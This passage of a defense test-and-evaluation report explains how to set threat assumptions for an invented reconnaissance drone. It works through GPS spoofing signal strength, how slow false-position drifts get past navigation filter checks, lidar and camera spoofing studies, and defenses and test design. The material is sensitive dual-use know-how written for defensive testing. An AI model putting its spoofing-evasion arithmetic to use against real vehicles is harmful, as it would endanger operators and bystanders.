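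One entry is also too narrow to serve as a whole adversary model. An opponent might first jam the drone, so that its receiver loses the satellites and starts searching, and then transmit the false signal. An army that wrote separate entries for jamming and spoofing could test each one without ever testing them together.

### What attacker grades leave out

A ready-made grade would save some of this work, and several schemes offer one. The Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of information technology products, scores the difficulty of an attack. An evaluator awards points for the time the attack takes, the expertise it needs, knowledge of the target, the opportunity for access and the equipment. The total falls into a band from basic to beyond high. A plausible scoring of version 1 looks like this:

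| Factor | Judgment for version 1 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 |
| Opportunity for access | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | Moderate band (14 to 19) | 15 |

The score is useful for comparing attacks on a payment card or a network device, where difficulty deters many attackers, but it is much less useful to a drone buyer. It gives no separate points for power, distance or the number of transmitters. If the opponent added an amplifier and transmitted 100 watts, the signal would be a hundred times as strong, but an evaluator could still class the equipment as specialised and arrive at 15. The method also treats a difficult attack as less of a concern, even though a national army can pay for experts and custom equipment whenever the target justifies it.

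NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) instead sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and what the attacker knows and controls. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully; in a black-box attack, they know almost nothing about its inner workings and may only be able to send it inputs and observe the answers. These categories would improve the knowledge and access fields for the drone's vehicle recogniser, but they are less useful for a false satellite signal, which deceives the receiver before any learned model is involved. The taxonomy also doesn't rank attackers or supply physical quantities, so a tester could not use it to set up a transmitter.

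The US Department of Homeland Security's *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework* (2022) sets four levels for how positioning, navigation and timing equipment, mainly for civil infrastructure, responds to an attack. Level 1 equipment can recover once the threat has gone. Level 2 equipment keeps working during the threat, though its errors may grow without limit. Level 3 sets a bound on those errors, and level 4 equipment continues without degradation. A buyer could write these levels into a requirement. However, they don't specify the strength of the attack, so a manufacturer could demonstrate level 3 against a weak spoofer without showing how the equipment handles a strong one.

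The schemes work better as checks on the template than as replacements for it. An army could require level 3 behaviour against version 1, use NIST's categories to describe what the opponent knows, and use the Common Criteria factors to ask how long the opponent would need to prepare. It would still have to supply the figures for power and distance itself.

### The likeliest opponent or the worst plausible one

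American documents differ on how capable an adversary to assume. AcqNotes says VOLT reports help managers assess a program against "likely threat capabilities" at the time the system is first ready for use. The Army's 2007 regulation describes broader assessments that cover a wider set of capabilities, those an adversary "might reasonably bring to bear". The 2020 policy's ten-year forecast extends further ahead, and the Air Force tells its analysts to focus on future threats, including emerging and disruptive technologies.

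The case for planning around the most likely opponent is mostly about cost. Suppose protection against a closer and more skilled spoofer adds $10,000 to each of the 500 hypothetical drones, or $5 million, while refitting them later would cost $20 million. If the army considers only these costs, early protection is worth buying when the chance of meeting the stronger opponent exceeds 25 percent. At 20 percent, the expected cost of refitting is $4 million, so waiting looks cheaper.

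That calculation omits the harm that may occur before the refit, when soldiers may fire at false coordinates and be attacked by the real vehicles. If the chance of facing the stronger opponent is 20 percent, early protection is the better choice once the army values that harm at more than $5 million. Even a small failure in combat can do that much harm. But an army that plans for every conceivable attack will end up with a drone too heavy or too expensive to use, or with no drone.

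The opponent's behaviour also depends on the purchase. Spoofing crews may stay 10 kilometres back today because nothing on the other side is worth the risk of going closer. Once 500 drones start finding their vehicles, they have a reason to take that risk. The opponent's most likely behaviour can therefore be different a year after the purchase, and an analyst who extrapolates from current habits will tend to underestimate the threat. The effect should be strongest for changes that are easy for the opponent, such as driving a truck forward or carrying a small transmitter on a drone.

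The army can use both opponents for different purposes. It can base the pass mark on the likely opponent, with some margin, because it has to be able to buy something. It can use the worst plausible opponent to set the outer limit of the tests beyond the pass mark, even if it decides not to pay for protection there. Without a rule for what counts as plausible, the group will argue about it at every meeting. One reasonable rule would include any capability that somebody has already demonstrated and that the opponent could afford and put into service before the date in the template. Under that rule, the tests for the invented drone would cover both a transmitter carried by a small aircraft and a gradual drift.

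### Evidence from an opponent that hides and misleads

The September 2025 guidebook warns that there are no reliable data on how adversaries will behave in a future war, and that adversaries conceal their capabilities and mislead American observers about them. Autonomous systems may prove ineffective, it adds, because their designs depended on accurate information about the adversary that nobody had. The guidebook doesn't specify how an analyst should adjust an estimate in response, which depends on whether adversaries are likely to be overstating or understating their capabilities.

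An opponent with a better spoofer has good reason to keep it off in peacetime, since foreign listeners could record each transmission. During exercises, the opponent can transmit at low power or keep its best crews at home. The strongest signal that analysts have recorded therefore shows only the minimum the opponent can do. Version 1 wrongly treats one observed exercise as a limit. The transmitter stayed 10 kilometres away that day, and the entry makes that distance a rule until 2038.

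Opponents can also use deception to exaggerate their abilities. One might display a spoofer that barely works, hoping that the other side delays a useful drone or adds unnecessary protection to it. An analyst who always doubles the observed threat would make those mistakes more likely.

The army can avoid some of this by using evidence that the opponent doesn't control. Signal strength depends on power and distance, whatever the opponent pretends. Commercial prices help establish the opponent's minimum capabilities, because an army can buy any equipment that a hobbyist can. Civil spoofing equipment is so cheap that the army can conclude, without secret sources, that the opponent could afford several transmitters. Version 1's assumption of one transmitter is then a guess about the opponent's intentions, and the source field should record that.

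The wording of an estimate can hide uncertainty as well. Air Force analysts must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysis. Under it, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. A statement that the spoofer will "likely" stay beyond 10 kilometres leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that it won't. When the program office copies the distance into a requirement without the word "likely", the requirement no longer shows that chance. The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can call something likely with low confidence, so a buyer should know both the likelihood and the confidence level.

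The Department of the Air Force requires analysts to make their reasoning traceable, calling this "critically important when forecasting threats that do not exist yet". In the invented case, a test engineer could trace the 10-kilometre figure to a single exercise, see that it was marked low-confidence, and ask for flights against a closer transmitter before the army signed the contract. The engineer would have no reason to ask if the test plan gave only the distance.

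## Putting numbers on sensor spoofing

Version 1 of the threat assumption for the invented drone describes a 1-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away that produces a sudden false position. Before booking a test range, an engineer can estimate on paper how strong the signal would be at the drone and whether the drone's software would use the false position.

### Signal strength at the drone

Engineers compare radio signals in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 20 dB is a factor of 100. They give absolute power in dBm, which counts decibels above or below one milliwatt, so one watt is 30 dBm. The standard formula for the loss in open space comes from the UN's telecommunications agency, in ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024):

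loss in dB = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 20 log₁₀(distance in km)

The main civil GPS signal uses 1,575.42 MHz. Over 10 kilometres the formula gives a loss of 32.4 + 63.9 + 20, or about 116 dB, so a 1-watt signal arrives at about −86 dBm.

That is a few billionths of a milliwatt. The US specification for GPS signals, *IS GPS 200N*, sets a minimum of −128.5 dBm near the ground, so the false signal is about 42 dB, or roughly 16,000 times, stronger. The comparison is accurate to within a few decibels at best, because the two figures assume different receiving antennas and satellites often deliver more than the minimum.

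The Earth's curvature blocks a 1-watt signal far short of 1,280 kilometres, the distance at which, by the formula alone, it would still match a satellite's. For antennas at heights of h₁ and h₂ metres, the radio horizon is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. That is 48 kilometres for a transmitter 3 metres up on a truck and a drone at 100 metres, and hills or buildings usually shorten it.

The drone's satellite antenna also offers some protection, because it points at the sky and picks up less from the ground. An antenna array adds more by combining several small antennas so that signals from a chosen direction largely cancel out. Suppose the invented drone's upward-facing antenna weakens ground signals by 20 dB, an array removes another 27 dB, and the receiver accepts a false signal once it is as strong as the real ones.

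| Protection on the invented drone | Reach of 1 watt in open space | Reach of 10 watts in open space | What sets the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,280 km | 4,050 km | The horizon, at 48 km |
| Upward-facing antenna (20 dB) | 128 km | 405 km | The horizon, at 48 km |
| The same antenna with an array (47 dB) | 5.7 km | 18 km | The antenna |

In the first two rows, ten times the power gives the opponent no advantage. In the third row, the array reduces the range from 48 kilometres to less than 6.

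The spoofing range also depends on the transmitter's height. If the opponent puts the same 1-watt transmitter on a small aircraft at 300 metres, the horizon moves out to about 112 kilometres, which more than doubles the range against a drone without an array. The range against a drone with an array changes little, because from several kilometres away the aircraft appears barely above the drone's level, and the upward-facing antenna still weakens the transmitter's signal.

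An aircraft flying at 6,000 metres, 10 kilometres away, appears about 30 degrees above the drone's horizon, where the antenna has to pick up satellites. If the antenna's 20 dB of protection disappears there, the array's remaining 27 dB can block a 1-watt signal only from 57 kilometres or farther, so the false signal gets through. The same transmitter on a truck 10 kilometres away would fail. An assumption that gives the transmitter's power and distance but not its height can't distinguish these two cases.

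### How a navigation filter checks a new position

A strong false signal can take over the receiver, but the drone doesn't steer by the receiver alone. Software called a navigation filter combines satellite positions, or fixes, with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Between fixes, the filter uses the inertial readings to predict the drone's position. When a new fix arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction. If the difference is small enough, the filter moves its estimate towards the fix by a fraction of that difference. Engineers call this fraction the gain.

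PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, turns the mismatch into a test ratio and ignores a fix when the ratio exceeds 1, according to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025). A long run of ignored fixes counts as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) describes the chi-square test that many filters use. The test assumes there is no attack and rejects that assumption only when the mismatch is too large to be ordinary noise. Passing the test therefore means only that the evidence of an attack was too weak, so an attacker who keeps each mismatch small may go undetected.

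Suppose the invented drone uses a simplified filter that receives one fix per second, has a gain of 0.2 and ignores any fix more than 15 metres from its prediction. A sudden jump of 100 metres exceeds that limit, so the filter ignores it.

Now suppose the false position drifts away from the true one at r metres per second. Each second the drift adds r metres to the mismatch, and the filter's last correction removes a fifth of what was there before:

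new mismatch = 0.8 × previous mismatch + r

The mismatch stops growing when a fifth of it equals r, so it settles at five times r. A drift of 2 metres per second gives a mismatch of 10 metres, below the limit of 15 metres. The mismatch would settle at that limit if the drift were 3 metres per second, so the filter accepts any slower drift for as long as it lasts.

| False signal | Mismatch | What the filter does | Error in the drone's estimated position |
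|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 100 m | 100 m | Ignores it at once | None |
| Drift of 1 m/s | Settles at 5 m | Accepts every fix | 596 m after ten minutes |
| Drift of 2 m/s | Settles at 10 m | Accepts every fix | 1,192 m after ten minutes |
| Drift of 4 m/s | Heads for 20 m | Ignores the seventh fix | 12 m when it refuses |

The example leaves out several things that a real filter has to handle:

- It has one dimension and no noise. Noise would push some mismatches over the limit, so a drift just under 3 metres per second would trigger refusals.
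- Its inertial sensors are perfect. Real ones drift, which adds to the mismatch or hides part of it.
- It checks only position. Many filters also compare speed, which could expose a drift sooner unless the attacker makes the speeds consistent too.
- Its limit is fixed. In many filters the limit widens while no fix gets through, so a jump that the filter refuses at first may pass later.
- The false position always starts from the drone's true one. The opponent would have to know where the drone is.

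The constant gain is less of a distortion. *SSD* (2025), a study of attacks on drone navigation, notes that the gain in such filters settles quickly and then stays constant. It also finds that the same false signal disturbs the position more when the drone is manoeuvring than when it flies straight, so a trial of straight flights could understate the problem.

The ArduPilot autopilot showed the same weakness in a simulation reported in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026). A slowly drifting false signal pushed a drone 1.10, 3.38 and 5.62 metres off position, while its telemetry showed no displacement and its built-in checks raised no alarm. A check did respond when the false signal suddenly stopped. The simulation supports the mechanism, but displacements of a few metres don't show that an attacker could sustain the drift for a kilometre.

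An opponent may not need to know the drone's software either. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) presents a mathematical analysis in which an attacker stays hidden by manipulating only the satellite signal, without a model of the drone or any tampering with its inertial sensors. Version 1 assumes that the opponent knows nothing about the drone's software, but that ignorance protects the drone less than it seems to.

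### Trials with real drones

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns et al., 2014) distinguishes overt attacks from covert ones, in which the attacker also tries to avoid detection by the receiver and the navigation filter. In a field test, Kerns and colleagues captured a small helicopter drone and gained rudimentary control of it, but the navigation errors became unrecoverable and the drone crashed.

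*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) had earlier described tests by the same research group at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was an unmodified commercial helicopter drone weighing about 4.5 kilograms, hovering 18 metres above the ground and 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signal made the receiver report that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot stood by to take over. The drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its filter used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height, which let the false signal affect the drone's height estimate. A designer who listed the altimeter as the height sensor would have thought the drone was safe from this attack.

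Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer it precisely, because the attacker needs to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, published in 2022, similarly found that DJI and Autel drones tested in a closed chamber were vulnerable, but that full control took careful adjustment of the signal in real time. An opponent only has to make the invented reconnaissance drone report the wrong coordinates, which takes less control than hijacking it, so the difficulty of hijacking gives the army little protection.

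Norway hosts a larger open-air trial each year called Jammertest, where organisers transmit jamming and spoofing signals at known times and power levels while visitors record how their receivers respond. The 2024 event drew more than 200 participants from 19 countries, according to *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025). One receiver's time and position jumped together once the spoofing power passed 20 dBm, or a tenth of a watt. Planners can't use that figure in a threat assumption without also knowing the distance between the transmitter and the receiver.

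For satellite navigation, an assumption therefore needs at least these quantities:

| Quantity | Why it changes the result |
|---|---|
| Signal strength at the drone, with the power and distance behind it | A receiver responds to what arrives at its antenna |
| Number, height and direction of transmitters | Height moves the horizon, and direction determines how much the antenna helps |
| Speed of the false movement | The filter may refuse a jump and accept a drift |
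| How well the opponent can track the drone | A drift has to start close to the true position |
| Duration | At 2 m/s, one minute costs the invented drone about 110 m and ten minutes about 1.2 km |
| Satellite systems and frequencies affected | A receiver that compares GPS with Galileo, the European system, can notice if only one is false |

### Lidar

Robotic ground vehicles often find obstacles with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure distance. An attacker can aim another laser at the sensor to make it detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of such attacks, describes an attacker's capability by how many false points the laser can create, how well the attacker can control the points' distance, pattern and shape, and whether the attack works on a moving vehicle.

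For years the last of these was the weak spot in the evidence. Earlier experimenters had worked at ranges of 15 metres or less, with targets that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that could follow a car's lidar from 110 metres away, and tried to hide a pedestrian from a car approaching at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They tested two recent lidars. One of them used pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor varies the spacing of its pulses so that it can recognise its own reflections. At 60 kilometres per hour the results were:

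| Distance to the pedestrian | No fingerprinting: hidden under attack | No fingerprinting: missed without attack | Fingerprinting: hidden under attack | Fingerprinting: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

For the lidar without fingerprinting, the attack accounted for nearly all the missed detections down to 20 metres, which Sato and colleagues give as the braking distance at that speed. With the other lidar, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres with or without the attack, so the 50 percent is not evidence that the attack worked at that distance. The two lidars also used different detection software, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

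The high-speed car carried a lidar, but the lidar's output didn't control the car. To test a complete self-driving vehicle, the researchers used a small platform running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car, at a top speed of 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, at up to 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a wall that didn't exist. The study didn't test attacks on a complete self-driving vehicle at road speed, so a tester who cites the 60 kilometres per hour figure should add that it applies to the sensor and its detection software.

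Whether a false reading leads to a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, describes one way hidden lidar points can lead to a collision. The attack has to be almost continuous, the vehicle has to be close to a moving object, and the software has to give lidar more weight than the other sensors when it combines them. A buyer can ask whether each of these conditions could apply to its own vehicle.

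Some vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, on real ground vehicles with three popular positioning methods. These attacks often failed in places full of distinctive features, such as city streets and building interiors, and a cautious analyst in 2025 could reasonably have recorded that as a limit. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) greatly improved the success rate in those places by changing the false lidar points over time. They also offered a defense that compares the lidar position with one from inertial sensors and reduces the error when the two disagree.

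Some attacks still work only at close range. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes using radio waves instead of laser light to interfere with a lidar's electronics. The attack hid objects more than 80 percent of the time, but only from within 4 metres of a car moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. An army might include this attack in its tests for vehicles at a checkpoint but not on an open road.

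The newer lidars are only partly protected. Random pulse timing defeats attacks that create false objects by predicting the next pulse. Fingerprinting blocks many attempts to hide objects, but Sato and colleagues got past it by using partial knowledge of how the sensor scans. On one lidar with fingerprinting, they removed 96 percent of the points across a view 20 degrees wide but only 38 percent across 60 degrees, so the assumption should specify the width of the hidden area. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and stronger fingerprints would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

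### Cameras

A person can deceive a camera without transmitting anything. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a pattern printed on an umbrella to attack drones that follow people. Such a drone draws a box around its target and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The pattern shrinks the box, so the drone flies closer. When the researchers tested a drone they had built themselves, with full knowledge of its tracking model, the attack always brought it close enough to capture or crash. Without that knowledge, they also achieved captures or crashes with three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir. They designed the pattern to get past defenses that check whether an object's appearance and movement are consistent from frame to frame. They concentrated on tracking within 20 metres, so their results don't show whether a similar pattern would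 affect a reconnaissance drone at 100 metres or more.

Many camera attacks fail when researchers try them on finished products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested patterns meant to hide road signs from a car. It combined three published attacks with two sign types, two models for designing the patterns and four commercial car models, which gave 30 usable combinations. The attack had no effect in 28 of them, for a success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent when they transferred the attacks from one academic model to another.

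The laboratory scores didn't even put the attacks in the right order. The attack with the highest published score, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9 percent, hid a stop sign from one car in all three attempts. Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons. Three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 percent, so the pattern across all 30 combinations is much better evidence than the result for any single one.

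One likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it once, even when it had been out of sight for a minute. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to spot a sign, and a pattern hides the sign 90 percent of the time. The pattern works on all ten chances only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and if it fails once, the car remembers the sign. The same memory makes false signs more effective. A false sign that works only 10 percent of the time still works at least once in 65 percent of drives with ten chances.

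The invented drone might behave in the same way if it keeps every vehicle it finds on its map. Camouflage would then have to work every time the drone looks, while a decoy would have to work only once. The army couldn't learn this by testing the recognition model on separate photographs. An assumption about a camera attack should therefore specify the distance, the viewing angle, the light, what the opponent knows about the model, and how long the deception has to last.

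### Defenses for satellite navigation

Tightening the filter is the cheapest defense. In the simplified filter, cutting the limit from 15 metres to 5 lowers the fastest drift it accepts from 3 metres per second to 1. But genuine position fixes can also be off by several metres, especially near buildings, so the filter would discard more good data. Lowering the gain also lowers the maximum drift, but it leaves more of the inertial sensors' errors uncorrected.

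A filter can also add up small mismatches over time. Ordinary noise partly cancels because its direction varies, but a steady drift keeps pushing the mismatch in the same direction. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) used this kind of detector to catch a spoofing attack in simulation. Such a detector should catch a drift of 2 metres per second in the invented drone, where the mismatch stays at 10 metres. A drift of 0.2 metres per second leaves a mismatch of only 1 metre, which is hard to separate from ordinary satellite errors. That drift would still put the drone about 120 metres off after ten minutes.

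Receivers can check the signal itself for signs of spoofing. A sudden rise in received power is suspicious, but Shepard and colleagues warned that a power monitor usually misses a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one. A receiver can also check for distortion where the false and real signals overlap, but reflections from buildings and the ground cause similar distortion, particularly when the receiver is moving.

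Antenna arrays can weaken a false signal before it reaches the receiver, which makes them the strongest protection in the link calculation. However, they add weight and cost. An array can typically suppress signals from one fewer direction than it has elements, so four transmitters in different places could overwhelm a four-element array.

Digital signatures let a receiver check where a navigation message came from. Galileo broadcasts them to civil users, and in January 2025 it was the only satellite system operating such a service, according to *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025). A signature doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine signal and sending it again later. The paper presents three attacks that mislead the receiver about the time so that old or forged signals look current. An accurate independent clock on board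 should make those attacks harder.

Other sensors can check the drone's position. Inertial sensors don't depend on outside signals, but cheap ones can be hundreds of metres off within minutes. A camera can compare the ground with known landmarks. In the simulation in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, the camera tracked the drone's true displacement to within 4 to 7 centimetres while the landmarks were in view. Beyond about 4 metres of displacement, the landmarks began to leave the picture and the error rose sharply. Darkness, cloud or open water would cause the same problem for the invented drone.

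Drones in a group can detect spoofing by comparing their positions, but this fails if the false signal shifts them all by the same amount, because the distances between them still look right. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes using differences in each drone's distance and angle to the transmitter, which are much larger for a nearby transmitter than for a distant satellite. All the evidence so far comes from simulation.

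Machine learning can combine several of these clues, but it needs examples that resemble the attack. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists three obstacles: a shortage of representative data, the small computers on drones and the difficulty of checking a detector in real flight. For *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026) trained 17 types of model to classify interference recorded in two outdoor areas. Accuracy reached nearly 99 percent when a model was tested in the area where it was trained, but fell substantially in the other area. A manufacturer that reports only the first kind of result for its spoofing detector has shown little about how it will perform in another country.

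*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a stricter test of a simpler detector, which is based on signal quality and received power. Its developers set the alarm thresholds with data from Stanford University, then checked them against data from the 2024 Norwegian trials, which they had not used in the design. They used the same type of receiver and antenna in both places, so the check covered a new location but not new equipment.

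Detecting spoofing helps only if the drone can then do something safe. The invented drone could stop using satellite positions, navigate by camera and mark its vehicle reports as unreliable. Soldiers would be less likely to fire at the wrong place, but they would have no usable coordinates. An opponent who can trigger the alarm at will can therefore stop the drone from doing its job without getting it to accept a false position.

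## Turning an assumption into tests

Before testing the invented drone against version 1, which assumes a 1-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away and a sudden false position, the army has to decide what counts as a success, which conditions to vary, what will stand in for the transmitter, where to run the test and how many flights to make. The US Department of Defense's manual for test plans, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), requires planners to set out these choices and to justify the threats they have chosen, citing the VOLT report or equivalent intelligence.

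### What counts as a success

Soldiers depend on the coordinates that the drone sends them, so the army should measure the accuracy of those coordinates rather than whether the receiver accepts the false signal. Suppose a flight over twelve parked vehicles succeeds if the drone reports at least nine of them to within 100 metres and marks any coordinates with a larger error as unreliable. Without the minimum of nine, a drone could pass by raising its spoofing alarm and reporting nothing.

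The army should count flights, not vehicles, because one false position shifts every report the drone makes while the error lasts. Twelve reports from one flight, whether all right or all wrong, therefore count as a single result.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a method called system-theoretic process analysis for finding what else could go wrong. A team lists the losses it wants to avoid and draws the system's control loops. For each command, it then asks what happens if the command is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For the invented drone, the army would count a spoofing warning that arrives after the coordinates as a failure, because it is little better than no warning. In a case the guidebook describes, experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft that was controlled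 by a neural network and had already been through its mandatory safety reviews. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures.

The army then chooses the conditions to vary. The invented plan has four, each with two settings:

| Condition | Setting A | Setting B | Reason to vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength at the drone | −86 dBm (1 watt at 10 km) | −80 dBm (1 watt at 5 km) | Adds a margin beyond version 1 |
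| Direction of the transmitter | Ahead | To one side | The antenna's protection depends on direction |
| Flight path | Straight | Frequent turns | Turning can make a false signal more disruptive |
| Surroundings | Open fields | Near buildings | Reflections make genuine positions less accurate |

The settings combine in 16 ways, and flying each combination twice takes 32 flights. Half the flights are straight and half have frequent turns, so testers can use all 32 to compare straight flight with turning, and the same 32 to compare open fields with buildings. Changing one condition at a time would need more flights for equally good comparisons, and would never test a drone that is turning near buildings.

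Testers should also record each error in metres. If the drone is 20 metres off on straight flights and 90 metres off on turning ones, it passes every time, but the army learns that it comes close to failing when it turns. A few more flights with the transmitter switched off would show how often the drone misses vehicles without interference.

### Building a stand-in for the transmitter

The threat surrogate doesn't have to match the real transmitter in every respect. A 10-milliwatt signal from 1 kilometre away is as strong when it reaches the drone as a 1-watt signal from 10 kilometres, so testers can use a low-power surrogate on a small test range.

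Moving the surrogate closer introduces other errors. If the drone flies 500 metres towards a surrogate 1 kilometre away, the signal becomes four times as strong, whereas the same movement towards a transmitter 10 kilometres away would strengthen it by only 11 percent. The army would therefore have to adjust the surrogate's power during the flight. It would also have to measure what reaches the drone with a separate recorder, because otherwise a drone might pass only because the surrogate was pointing the wrong way.

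In the United States, a joint team from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the checking of surrogates against intelligence. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the team estimates how far each surrogate may differ from the real threat. It oversaw or advised on 14 such validation efforts in fiscal year 2025. It also helps obtain foreign equipment, which testers can use directly or take apart to build a copy. When no real example is available, the team supplies intelligence data on the threat's characteristics. Beyond radio threats, it helped arrange for a test centre to imitate an adversary's lasers against the lidar of an autonomous Army transport vehicle.

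A surrogate can match the intelligence and still be wrong. Suppose analysts estimate that the opponent's transmitter transmits at 1 watt, engineers build a 1-watt surrogate, and a reviewer confirms that it matches the estimate. If the real transmitter transmits at 4 watts, the review can't reveal the error, because the reviewer checked the surrogate against the same estimate the engineers used to build it. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) guards against this mistake in simulations by forbidding testers to validate a model with the data they used to build it. A better check for the surrogate would be to compare it with a recording of the real signal that the engineers hadn't used.

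Sometimes no recording exists. Suppose analysts suspect that the opponent is developing a transmitter that can move the false position gradually, but nobody has captured one or heard it transmit. The simulation manual allows several partial substitutes for live data:

- Testers can break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. Laboratory results may be good enough for one part without being good enough for the whole.
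- They can vary the uncertain values and see which ones change the result.
- They can compare the model with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it.
- They can use physical laws to extend results to conditions where they have no data, provided they state the limits and estimate the uncertainty.

Testers can use physics to calculate how the suspected transmitter's signal weakens with distance, but nobody knows how accurately the opponent can track the drone. The testers could try tracking errors of 5, 20 and 80 metres. If the drone accepted the false signal at 5 and 20 metres but rejected it at 80, the analysts could narrow their research to whether the opponent can track a small drone to within about 20 metres. Until they knew, the report should give the result for each tracking error rather than a single pass or fail. According to the manual, a lack of live data may sometimes prevent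 accreditation, the official decision that a model is good enough for a particular use.

Old test equipment is a more ordinary problem. Defense News reported that much of the soldiers' jamming equipment at a June 2025 drone trial in Alaska was more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan, and that at first it had less effect than the organisers had hoped. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the office's report for fiscal year 2025, calls for more surrogates, of more kinds, for modern GPS and data link jammers. It also warns that leading adversaries develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated models of them. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. Passing a test against an old jammer does not show that a drone can resist a modern one, so the planning manual requires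 testers to describe each surrogate's limitations.

### From a computer to an open field

The army can run parts of the test in four kinds of place, and each leaves out something that another includes.

| Place | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | How the navigation software responds to thousands of false signals | Any behaviour of the real receiver that the programmers left out |
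| Receiver fed by cable | How the real receiver responds to signals of exactly known strength and timing | How the antenna picks up or suppresses those signals |
| Shielded chamber | How the antenna, receiver and other electronics respond together, from several directions | A long flight, real terrain or soldiers at work |
| Open-air range | Whether soldiers can do their job with the drone under attack | Exactly repeatable conditions, or attacks that the authorities won't allow |

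A cable gives the tester the most control, but it bypasses the antenna, which may be the drone's main protection. The tester can feed an antenna array's electronics through a separate cable for each element, but must then calculate the small differences between the signals. An error could make the array look better or worse than it is.

The 2025 guidebook recommends alternating between methods that cover many conditions, such as faster-than-real-time simulations, and small numbers of realistic tests that check the results. It also recommends that the government own its simulations, to keep them separate from the developer's goals. For the invented drone, the army might simulate 10,000 flights, find that the drone comes closest to failing when it turns near buildings, and test those turns first in real flights. If the measured errors are twice as large as the simulated ones, engineers should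 correct the simulation before relying on its other results.

A large number of simulated flights can make testers overconfident. The formula they use for real flights would put the success rate above 99.97 percent, with 95 percent confidence, after 10,000 successes without a failure. But that rate applies only to the simulated drone. If the programmers assumed that the receiver always detects a jump, it will do so in all 10,000 flights, whether or not a real receiver would.

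### Getting permission to transmit

A small transmitter can interfere with GPS receivers far outside a test range. In open space, the surrogate's 10 milliwatts would still match the strength of a satellite signal 128 kilometres away. Hills and the Earth's curvature protect most people on the ground, but an airliner at 10,000 metres would have a clear line of sight from that distance. (An antenna on top of its fuselage would give it some protection.)

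In the United States, tests that interfere with GPS or communications require approval. Defense News listed the Pentagon, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission among the bodies that regulate them. The military also has its own rulebook for such interference, and an older edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011), covers tests, training and exercises in both countries.

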